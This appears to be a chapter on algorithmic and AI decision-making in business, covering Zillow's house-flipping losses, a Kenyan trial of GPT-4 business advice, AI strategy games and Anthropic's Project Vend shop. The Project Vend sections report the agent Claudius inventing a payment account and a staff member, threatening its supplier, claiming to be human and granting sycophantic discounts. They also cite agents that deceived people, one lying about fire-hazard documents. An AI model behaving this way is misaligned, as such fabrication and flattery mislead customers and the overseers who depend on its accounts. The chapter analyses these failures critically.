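Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had presumably agreed to buy but not yet bought. At the upper estimate, the losses total $569 million, or about $32,000 for each of the nearly 18,000 homes involved. Unlike a retailer, which can cancel a bad reordering rule overnight, Zillow had to keep buying houses it knew were too expensive.

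### A forecast in a changing market

Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices, which he said had proved far less predictable than Zillow expected. He also said that further growth would make the company's earnings too volatile.

According to Zillow's petition, house prices at first rose so fast that the company adjusted its offers upward to avoid offering owners too little. When the rise slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, the same adjustments pushed purchase prices above what the houses later sold for. This is a case of distribution shift, but the people who corrected the software also failed to anticipate the slowdown.

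An instant buyer can lose money even if prices don't fall. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and the software forecasts that prices will rise by 1% a month. In five months the house should sell for about $420,000. If repairs and selling costs come to $20,000, the company can pay $400,000 and break even. If prices stay flat instead, it loses $20,000.

It also loses about $20,000 on every similar house it bought that month. If a company buys 10,000 houses with a typical error of $20,000 each, and the errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the total error is typically about $2 million (20,000 × √10,000). If a common cause makes the company overestimate every price by $20,000, it loses $200 million. Buying more houses averages out errors specific to one house, such as an unnoticed roof leak, but not errors caused by a slowdown in the whole market.

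The renovation backlog made the problem worse. If a house waits three extra months for a builder, the company has to forecast its price eight months ahead instead of five, and pay to hold it longer.

Forecast error clearly contributed to Zillow's losses, since Barton admitted that errors had reached 7% in some cases. But Zillow chose how much money to risk on its forecasts. A company that knows its price forecasts could be off by 7% can offer less, buy fewer houses or keep enough capital to cover a bad year's losses.

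### Owners who know more than the buyer

Adverse selection can cost an instant buyer money even when the market is steady. Suppose three homes have identical data, so the software values each at $300,000. They are worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, perhaps because one is next to a noisy bar and another has a new kitchen that appears in no public record. The owners know what their homes are worth, so if the company offers $300,000 for each, the owner of the best house refuses and the other two accept. The company pays $600,000 for two houses worth $580,000, losing an average of $10,000 a home even though the software's valuations of all three were right on average.

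Buying more houses on the same terms multiplies the loss because it doesn't improve the mix of houses. The company loses $1 million a month at 100 homes a month, and would lose $50 million a month, or $600 million a year, at Zillow's goal of 5,000.

Lowering the offer helps, but it also drives away the owners of better houses. If owners cared only about price, the company could avoid a loss only by offering $280,000 or less, and at best it would get the worst house. Instant buying can work because some owners will accept less for a quick and certain sale. Suppose each owner would accept $15,000 less. To buy a house, the company must then offer at least its true value minus $15,000. The table shows the company's total profit or loss, before repairs and other costs, for the three homes above and for three that are more alike.

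| True values | Buy one home | Buy two homes | Buy all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000, $300,000, $320,000 | Offer $265,000, gain $15,000 | Offer $285,000, gain $10,000 | Offer $305,000, lose $15,000 |
| $295,000, $300,000, $305,000 | Offer $280,000, gain $15,000 | Offer $285,000, gain $25,000 | Offer $290,000, gain $30,000 |

If the homes vary a lot, the company does best to buy only one and loses money if it buys all three. If they are similar, it should buy them all. A target for the number of homes bought may therefore do no harm on an estate of near-identical houses but lead to ruinous losses in an old neighbourhood where houses vary, even though the software's price forecasts are right on average in both places.

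Competition between buyers adds another loss, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose two companies bid on a house, and each company's offer is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low, independently of the other's. The owner takes the higher offer. That offer is too high three times out of four and too low once, so the winning company overpays by $10,000 on average. This happens even if the owner knows nothing about house prices.

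*Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2020), published before Zillow's exit, found that instant buyers resold houses quickly and earned a spread of about 5% between the buying and selling price. A simple formula using the houses' recorded features explained the companies' prices well, as one would expect if software had set them. The companies favoured places where houses sell easily and automated valuations are accurate.

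The four economists then built a model of a housing market with adverse selection to explain why dealers are so rare. An instant buyer's main product is speed, but a fast purchase leaves little time to find problems the algorithm misses. If the dealer takes the time to inspect every house thoroughly, it prices them better but offers owners little advantage over an ordinary sale. In the model, automated pricing is a workable compromise only for houses that are easy to value and quick to sell, whose owners least need an instant buyer. Better pricing technology would extend the business only slightly, because the dealer would still have to find a buyer for every house.

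This research helps explain why Zillow found it hard to grow profitably, but it doesn't measure how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection. If the effect had been steady, Zillow should have seen it in 2019 and 2020 and could have lowered its offers to compensate. Adverse selection alone therefore doesn't explain why so much of the loss came in late 2021.

### Project Ketchup

Investors put much of the blame on management. Their lead plaintiff, a construction business owner and former Zillow shareholder, sets out their account in *Brief in Opposition* (Jaeger, 2026), his reply to Zillow's petition. By early 2021, Zillow was buying homes more slowly than its rivals. The investors allege that in March it began Project Ketchup, an internal programme to catch up. Purchasing managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.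 Jaeger argues that higher offers, not better models, produced the growth.

No court has ruled on whether this is true, and some of the details come from former employees. But in its petition, Zillow accepts that it manually adjusted its algorithms, and describes this as an effort to improve accuracy in a rising market. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about why people raised the prices.

The three-home example shows why overlays would have been tempting. Adding 7% to a $300,000 offer raises it to $321,000, which all three owners accept. The company buys three homes instead of two, including the best one, and a manager with a purchase target would see only that improvement. But the average loss per home rises from $10,000 to $21,000, and the total loss rises from $20,000 to $63,000.

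An overlay on every price also differs from the car-parts merchants' overrides, which could draw on private knowledge of a particular product. A general increase contains no information about any one house, so it improves the offers only if the software's prices are too low nearly everywhere. That may have been true for a while in 2021, when Zillow missed purchase targets because its algorithms had underestimated the rise in prices. Some upward correction was reasonable then, but Zillow needed a rule for removing it, such as an expiry date or an automatic check against recent resale prices.

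The investors point out that Zillow overpaid by an average of 5% to 7%, roughly the size of the overlays. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because 7% was the largest overlay and an unexpected slowdown could have caused a similar gap. A better test would compare similar houses that Zillow bought in the same city and week with different overlays. If losses rose with the size of the overlay, the investors' case would be much stronger.

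Project Ketchup allegedly also reduced repair work and contractors' pay. Many contractors then did less work for Zillow or refused new jobs, and houses that it couldn't sell piled up. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labour and supplies. By either account, it was buying houses much faster than it could prepare them for sale.

### Which decisions the software made

Zillow's software estimated what houses were worth and what they would later sell for, and it generated some of the initial offers. Executives chose to enter the business, aim for 5,000 homes a month, accept thin margins and borrow billions of dollars. According to the investors, managers also raised all of the software's prices and cut contractors' pay. Executives then decided to close the business.

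Zillow had delegated prediction and part of its pricing to software, but not the decision to expand. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the software supplied predictions and people judged what an error would cost. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether software can decide when a company should grow, though it is better evidence about the danger of letting people with a growth target change the prices.

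One control would have helped whichever explanation is correct. Zillow could have set a limit on unsold houses, tied to the number its contractors could repair, and stopped buying automatically when it reached the limit. This would not have made the forecasts more accurate or the owners less well informed, but it would have capped the number of houses on which Zillow could be wrong. A manager without a purchase target could have held the right to raise the limit. (Directors' duty to monitor such risks is a matter for the later section on company law.)

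### The shareholders' lawsuit

The shareholders sued over what Zillow had told them about its models. In August 2021, its finance chief attributed the rapid growth in purchases to improved pricing models. According to the shareholders, managers had secured those homes by paying more. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and said the company had disclosed the risks of the venture, which then failed.

Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the case proceed, and in August 2024 he allowed it to continue as a class action on behalf of people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. The appeals judges wrote that Zillow's November 2021 disclosures suggested that earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.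 The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in early October 2026.

Three weeks later, on 28 October, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. A judge must still approve the deal. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expects insurance to cover about $48 million, according to Stempel in *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*, a French version of a Reuters report. The court had scheduled a trial for September 2027, but if the judge approves the settlement, no jury will decide between the two accounts of Project Ketchup.

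### Opendoor kept buying

Opendoor, an American company founded in 2014, had been buying homes this way for years before Zillow. In the third quarter of 2021 it reported buying 15,181 homes, over 50% more than Zillow, and a gross profit of about $202 million. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies didn't buy the same houses in the same places, but Opendoor's results make it hard to blame Zillow's losses entirely on the market or on the number of homes it bought. The prices Zillow paid and its trouble with repairs seem to have mattered a good deal.

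Opendoor, which specialised in instant buying, also failed to price houses safely when mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened a year later. In the third quarter of 2022 it wrote down its houses by $573 million, slightly more than Zillow's highest estimate for its own write-downs, and it lost about $1.4 billion over the year. Opendoor survived by cutting its purchases from about 35,000 homes in 2022 to about 11,000 in 2023.

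Opendoor bought only 1,169 homes in the third quarter of 2025. Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive that September, thought the company had grown too cautious. He planned to buy more homes at narrower margins, resell them faster and use AI in much more of the work. In November 2025 he set a goal of reaching break-even by the end of 2026, measured over the following 12 months using the company's own adjusted profit figure.

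Like Opendoor, Zillow had wanted to buy many houses at thin margins. Faster resale would make this plan safer for Opendoor, because it would need to forecast prices over a shorter period and would hold fewer houses when prices fell. But it would do little to reduce adverse selection. To grow profitably at narrower margins, Opendoor would still have to learn more about each house before buying it, or find more owners who would accept a lower price for a quick sale.

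## AI advice on growth: the Kenyan trial and tests of strategic judgement

Zillow used software to price houses, but its executives decided how fast to grow. A language model can advise on growth itself, including which products to add or markets to enter. The most direct evidence on whether that advice earns a business more money comes from a 2023 randomised trial in Kenya. Researchers have also tested models on business plans and in simulated companies.

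### The Kenyan trial

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included poultry farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to about $340 near the top.

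The researchers picked 322 owners at random and gave them free use of a WhatsApp business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. An owner could ask it anything about the business. It replied with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about any of them. Its only information about a business was what the owner typed. The assistant only gave advice, and owners still made the decisions.

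The other 318 owners received links to training guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo because owners rarely use them. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned them afterwards.

The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the assistant became available and four times after. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single index, measured in standard deviations. The owners reported these figures themselves. Since 97% of them completed every survey, dropouts can't explain much of the results.

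On average, the assistant made almost no difference. In the 2024 version of the study, Otis and colleagues estimated the assistant's effect at 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. In the raw figures in the study's appendix, average monthly profits afterwards were 25,987 shillings with the assistant and 25,699 without it, a difference of about 1%.

But the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners whose earlier results were above and below the median. In the latest version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant worsened the results of the lower group by nearly 10% and may have improved those of the higher group by over 15%. In the 2024 version, the loss was 8%. The loss is more certain than the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correction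 for multiple tests. Earlier experiments on narrower work, such as answering customers' messages, had found that AI helped the weakest workers most.

It's less clear whether the owners without the assistant were using AI. According to the appendix, 36% of all the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and nothing stopped them from continuing. If they did, the trial measured the effect of adding a tailored assistant, not of having AI at all. But the 36% figure is hard to reconcile with a later account, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, where the researchers write that 80% had never used a generative AI tool.

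### Same advice, different choices

The difference does not seem to come from successful owners asking better questions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell from an owner's questions whether the business had been doing well, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The advice was also much the same for successful and less successful owners.

Weaker and stronger owners used the assistant differently. Among weaker owners without it, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It did not raise the share among stronger owners, who tended to describe changes that fitted their business. For example, an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

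Discounts are easy to carry out, but a shop can easily lose profit by offering them. A shop that buys a product for $7 and sells it for $10 makes $3 on each one. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes $2 on each and must sell 50% more to earn the same profit.

This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the trial's main result, because the researchers looked for it after they had seen the split. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave a different explanation, that struggling owners asked for help with harder tasks.

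The appendix also shows that 55% of stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the 53% of weaker owners with it. So discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. Perhaps they suited the stronger businesses better, or perhaps the weaker owners carried them out badly; the survey answers don't show which. Stronger owners were also more likely to mention the assistant when they described their changes, but owners whose sales have just gone up have more reason to credit it.

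David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to get the most out of AI advice, and that human coaches may help those who lack it. He estimated that the assistant itself costs a few dollars per owner.

### If the software had acted on its own advice

The trial didn't test an assistant that could change prices or order stock by itself. Suppose an assistant makes five suggestions to a shop, of which one would raise profit by 12%, two would have no effect and two would cut profit by 6%. An owner who knows her customers might pick the first, while another might pick a discount that sounds familiar but is one of the two that cut profit. Software that picked at random would leave profit unchanged on average.

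Delegation would then hurt the stronger owner and help the weaker one, the reverse of what advice did in Kenya. But software need not pick at random. If it favours the advice that appears most often in business writing, it will choose the discount every time and do as badly as the weaker owner. If it has access to the shop's sales records, or can try a discount for a week and then withdraw it, it may do better than either owner.

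A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but somebody would still have to tell it that a street has no reliable electricity. In their later account, the researchers suggest giving the software an owner's business data and finances. That seems sensible before giving it any authority.

The trial also suggests that having a person approve each change may not make delegation safe. In Kenya every change needed the owner's approval, and the weaker owners still approved changes that seem to have hurt them. Owners may therefore be poor at checking the software in the businesses that most need it checked.

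### Models as strategists

Strategic judgement is easier to test on business plans, because nobody has to carry them out. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used plans from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and concluded that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, report that evaluators had a slight preference, of 0.14 standard deviations, for plans that GPT-3.5 had edited. The model's own scores for start-ups had a correlation of 0.52 with expert judges' scores, and so accounted for about 27% of the variation in them.

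Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, asked several AI models to rank business models, 60 in each of two studies. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts' rankings. As with Zillow's houses, though, averaging can't remove an error that all the evaluations share.

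Both studies also measure agreement with experts, who are often wrong about start-ups. A model would therefore score badly if its judgement were better than theirs, and could get a perfect score only by repeating their mistakes.

Simulated companies avoid this problem because the game produces a result. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir led an experiment at the University of Cambridge in which GPT-4o ran a simulated carmaker. According to The Hub News, 344 people took part between February and July. Each round covered one financial year and allowed more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to raise the company's market value for as long as they could without being fired by a virtual board.

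Heise online's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o beat the human players on almost every measure and was especially good at designing appealing cars at low cost. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed any of the students. GPT-4o had pushed hard for growth and couldn't adapt when the game introduced a slump like the one in the coronavirus pandemic. The best students had expanded more carefully and had more room to change course.

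The executives who played made the same mistake as the model, growing aggressively before a shock, and the board dismissed both sooner than the students. Zillow's managers also made this mistake.

This game is limited evidence for Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement that AI could "significantly outperform" human chief executives in data-driven tasks. The researchers compared the model with only four people, the two best students and two executives, according to The Lowdown Blog (2024), which reprinted their article from *Harvard Business Review*.

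Allen and McDonald ran a much larger test on 34 models. They used an eight-period teaching game about a battery maker, which must divide its research budget between an established technology that starts with about 80% of sales and a new one that has the rest. They disguised the game's identifying details so that the models couldn't rely on anything they had read about it, and compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students who had played it before.

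The early models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did badly. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's small o3-mini came first. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, the leading models of mid-to-late 2025, did worse than both the students and some of the older, lighter models. The newer models made high profits from the established battery but invested too little in the new one.

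How serious that is depends on how much the new battery should count. Allen and McDonald's score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end of the game. An owner who planned to sell the company and cared mostly about profit until then might have been happy with GPT-5. The score includes what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement, here about how much future growth is worth, and the models' decisions may have reflected a different valuation.

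Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date. The more lasting finding is that gains in fields such as mathematics and coding stopped bringing gains in this game. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that the newest model is the best one to consult about expansion. The result also qualifies the hope that AI would curb managers' empire-building, because these models avoided it by neglecting an investment that the company needed.

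Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Performance is easy to measure over eight rounds of a battery game, but not for a decision to enter a new country, which may take years to succeed or fail.

### Prediction, theory and a market with no history

Some scholars think better models won't solve the problem. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI makes predictions from existing data, while people can reason from a theory of what causes what. The difference matters when somebody rightly believes something that the data don't yet support, which they call a data–belief asymmetry.

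Their main example is flight. Before 1903, powered, heavier-than-air flying machines had a record of failure, and anyone forecasting from that record would have expected the next one to fail too. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a wing and its controls needed to do. They used it to choose their experiments, which produced data that nobody had before.

The argument can be tested on a hypothetical company that sells detergent from refill machines and is thinking of entering a country where nobody sells it that way. Based on similar ventures elsewhere, it has a 15% chance of success. Success would earn $4 million and failure would cost $1 million, so entering would lose $250,000 on average, and on this forecast the company should stay out.

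A manager notices that many families there earn money by the day and buy detergent in tiny sachets, which are expensive per wash. She thinks a machine selling detergent in any amount, however small, would undercut the sachets. The chance of success is 55% if she is right and 5% if she is wrong. She gives herself a 20% chance of being right, so these estimates are consistent with the overall forecast of 15%.

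Her theory is still valuable because it suggests a test. For $100,000, the company can put ten machines in one district and see whether families switch from sachets. If the test is always right and the company enters only when it confirms her theory, entry is worth $1.75 million on average, and the plan as a whole is worth $250,000 (0.2 × $1.75 million − $100,000). The forecast was accurate, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed this opportunity.

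The best reply is that a language model can propose theories too. People have written a great deal about how poor households shop, and a model trained on that writing could easily suggest the sachet theory. If the model is an agent with a budget, it can also order the ten machines and read the results, so it isn't limited to past data. Felin and Holweg could object that it is only recombining what people have already written, but the company needs a theory that turns out to be true, even if it isn't original.

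The example of flight also relies on hindsight. Many people had theories about how to fly, and most of their machines stayed on the ground or crashed. A fair comparison would count the failed theories too.

At the detergent company's prices, a $100,000 test pays for itself if the theory behind it has more than about a 6% chance of being right (100,000 ÷ 1,750,000). The same threshold applies whether a manager or a model proposes the theory. Researchers could therefore settle the dispute with evidence, by giving people and models the same unfamiliar markets and counting how often each side's theories pass a test. None of the studies described here has done this.

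The newer models stuck with the old battery, which Allen and McDonald see as a sign of the backward-looking reasoning that Felin and Holweg describe. This is weak support for Felin and Holweg, though, because the models that beat the students were also trained on past text, and they invested in the new battery at the right time.

For now, the reply seems stronger where tests are cheap. An agent could rent out gaming accessories in an internet café for a week and lose very little money if its theory were wrong. Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger when the only real test is to build the factory, because somebody must then decide which theory to fund before any data exist.

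### When competitors ask the same model

Even good advice can lose its value if every competitor follows it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human judgement or with a more accurate algorithm that both share. Each may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they may hire better people if neither uses it, because firms that judge independently can spot good candidates the other has overlooked.

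Choosing products adds a further difficulty, because two shops can stock the same one and split its customers. Suppose two shops can each add one product. The better product earns $1,000 a month in profit and the other $400, and the shops share the profit equally if they choose the same one. Suppose also that a language model always identifies the better product, while each owner, using her own judgement, does so 60% of the time. The table shows a shop's average profit.

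| This shop | If the other shop follows the model | If the other owner decides for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | $500 | $700 |
| Owner decides for herself | $460 | $548 |

Each shop earns more by following the model, whatever its neighbour does. So both follow it and earn $500, although they would have earned $548 if both owners had relied on their own, worse judgement. Customers also get less variety, though they may gain if the shops compete by cutting prices.

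The trap disappears if the second product is good enough. If it were worth $600 instead of $400, a shop that knew its neighbour was following the model would do better by choosing it. An agent could work this out by checking what nearby shops sell, but if many agents launched products at the same time, they would have nothing to check.

The Kenyan trial gives some idea of how much a model's advice varies in practice. Otis and colleagues counted 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common one, community engagement, came up only 59 times. These counts overstate the variety, because the same idea often had several names. Loyalty schemes, for example, appear under five names in the appendix's list of the most frequent suggestions, with 104 mentions in all.

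How owners used the advice matters more for competition. The assistant made discounts and advertising more common among weaker owners, so it probably made their businesses more alike. Among stronger owners, those with the assistant used about 20% more unusual words to describe their changes than those without it, which suggests that their businesses became more distinctive. This variety came partly from the owners' choices, and some of it would probably disappear if software chose for them.

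Using a different supplier's model may not help much. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 come from competing companies, and all fell behind the students in the battery game. Three rival battery makers could each have used a different one of these models and still have underinvested in the same new technology.

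## Anthropic's office shop, run by Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic let its own model, Claude, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and set the prices itself, whereas the assistant in the Kenyan trial could only suggest discounts for the owner to offer. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend and nicknamed the shopkeeping agent Claudius. Its partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company that had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation of a similar business.

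### What Claudius controlled

According to *Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, the company instructed Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius started with a sum of money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could sell anything, not only snacks, but Anthropic warned it against ordering far more than the shop could hold, which was about ten items per slot in the machine and 30 of each product in storage.

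Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. It could also keep notes of things like its cash balance. It needed the notes because a month of shopkeeping would produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The software that supplies a model's tools, memory, instructions and permissions is called a harness.

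Claudius used these tools to choose products, set their prices, and decide when to restock or drop them. Nobody reviewed its prices before they took effect. Andon's staff did the physical work of filling the shelves, and Claudius's instructions listed an hourly fee for their labour. Andon also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach the outside world.

### A month of losses

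The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a chart of the decline that runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The steepest fall came after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then made similar requests. Claudius quoted them prices without doing any research, so what could have been its most profitable product line became its worst.

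Claudius also passed up a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost about $15 online in the United States, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It could have made about $85, which was about two-fifths of the month's loss.

Claude charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out. It responded to high demand with a price increase only once, raising the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

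Claudius usually gave discounts to customers who asked for them. It handed out discount codes on Slack, let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A shop that takes a quarter off nearly every sale must mark its goods up by a third just to recover what it paid for them. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

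For a time Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account on Venmo, a payment app, that it had made up.

Claude's strangest errors began on 31 March, when it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. After a real Andon employee pointed this out, its messages turned hostile and it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It stopped claiming to be human only after writing notes about an imaginary meeting where security explained everything as an April Fool's joke.

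Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. It admits that the set-up was partly misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The episode doesn't seem to have cost the shop any money, but Claudius had invented a conversation and, because of it, threatened to drop the only people who could fill its shelves. A larger business could lose a good supplier that way.

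### Missing tools, poor judgement and the habit of pleasing

Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on the harness and suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Both are plausible, but each explains only some of the failures.

Better tools would have helped most with the tungsten cubes. Claudius had no constant display of what it had paid for each item, so it could easily sell at a loss without noticing. Even so, it could have looked up the price of tungsten before making an offer.

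The discounts seem to come more from a habit of pleasing people than from a lack of tools. A customer had told Claudius that a staff discount in a staff shop is a price cut for everybody. Claudius agreed as readily as it had with the customers who wanted discounts, but its memory was poor and it soon went back to offering them.

Neither explanation fits the Irn-Bru, because Claudius could search the web for the drink and selling it would have pleased the customer. That failure seems to be plain poor business sense, as does the Coke Zero. But Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk, and it started taking advance orders for unusual items after an employee suggested it. It could also say no to some customers, and refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

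A separate problem is that language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, as Claude did with the bank details and the blue blazer. Other models do this too. In a summary of its first safety report, Andon Labs (2025) listed deliberate deception and extreme sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the faults of the agents in its vending machines. One agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, lied about fire-hazard documents.

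How a firm should fix an agent like Claudius depends on the fault. It can add a missing cost column in an afternoon. If the agent lacks business sense, a better model may help, although the battery game in the previous section is a reason not to rely on that. If the agent gives way to customers, it needs limits that they can't persuade it to lift.

### Required checks and a second line of products

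Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December. Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and kept changing the harness. It also gave Claudius a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London to run. Anthropic's staff, not Claudius, decided to expand, because colleagues in the other offices felt left out.

The results improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart from Anthropic that shows heavy weekly losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Anthropic is a little more cautious, reporting that loss-making weeks largely disappeared but that the business couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

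Several of the changes addressed earlier mistakes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It could compare suppliers in a web browser and track customers, orders and deliveries in a customer-records system. It could also create payment links, which gave customers a real way to pay and let it collect the money before ordering. Anthropic still did not let Claudius make payments itself, so that a person checked every purchase. Claudius had full control over prices but could only propose orders, the reverse of the usual arrangement in retail, where software places routine orders by itself.

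Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. It then tended to quote higher but more realistic prices and delivery times. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from its mistakes. Checklists are particularly useful to an agent that doesn't remember its own mistakes.

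Anthropic also added a second agent, Clothius, to design and order custom goods such as T-shirts and hats. Its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, which sold at a profit margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's brand sold at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier after Andon bought a laser machine and could engrave the cubes itself. Anthropic credits part of Clothius's success to a clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

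It isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and sites over the same few months and never ran the old version beside the new one. Employees who had spent the spring trying to get free tungsten had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from customers making fewer demands. Anthropic could have checked this by sending Claudius the same set of awkward requests every month and counting how many it granted.

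Nobody independent audited the profits. Anthropic makes Claude, and Andon both built the machines and helped assess the results. Both companies have been frank about the failures, which is some reassurance. But the agents still needed what Anthropic calls a great deal of human support, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it deducted the cost of that support from the profits. Even one afternoon a week of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the shop earns.

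### An AI chief executive

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack. Cash announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that margins must not fall below 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or nearly nine requests in ten. Many of these were probably what Feng and colleagues call meaningless approvals, though given by a machine rather than a person.

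Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which could leave a shop worse off even with fewer discounts. Suppose a shop sells products for $10 each and gives 100 discounts of 20% and 20 full refunds a month, at a cost of $400 in revenue (100 × $2 + 20 × $10). If it then gives 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost rises to $640 (20 × $2 + 60 × $10). Anthropic didn't publish the actual numbers of discounts and refunds, but it concedes that its shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

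Cash made other mistakes that a spreadsheet would have avoided. In one message it gave the quarter's revenue target as $15,000 and sales so far as $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Some mornings Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

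Anthropic attributes this to Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. As in the earlier store-opening example, a second opinion is worth much less when both sides tend to make the same mistakes. If Cash was as easily swayed by sad stories as Claudius, it would approve most of the unwise concessions Claudius proposed.

The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic never reported trying a boss built on another company's model. That might not have helped much, since three rival companies' models all neglected the new technology in the battery game. A second reason, which seems at least as important, is that Cash appears to have learned about the shop largely from Claudius, so it could add little except an opinion. A required price check adds an outside fact, the supplier's price, which a persuasive customer can't change.

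Even the price check was only an instruction, though. Anthropic put it in the prompt, and an agent can ignore or misread a prompt. A stricter version would be a checkout program that rejected any price below cost unless a person approved it. (A shop sometimes has good reason to sell below cost, for instance when its sandwiches are about to go off.)

### Onions, guards and an election

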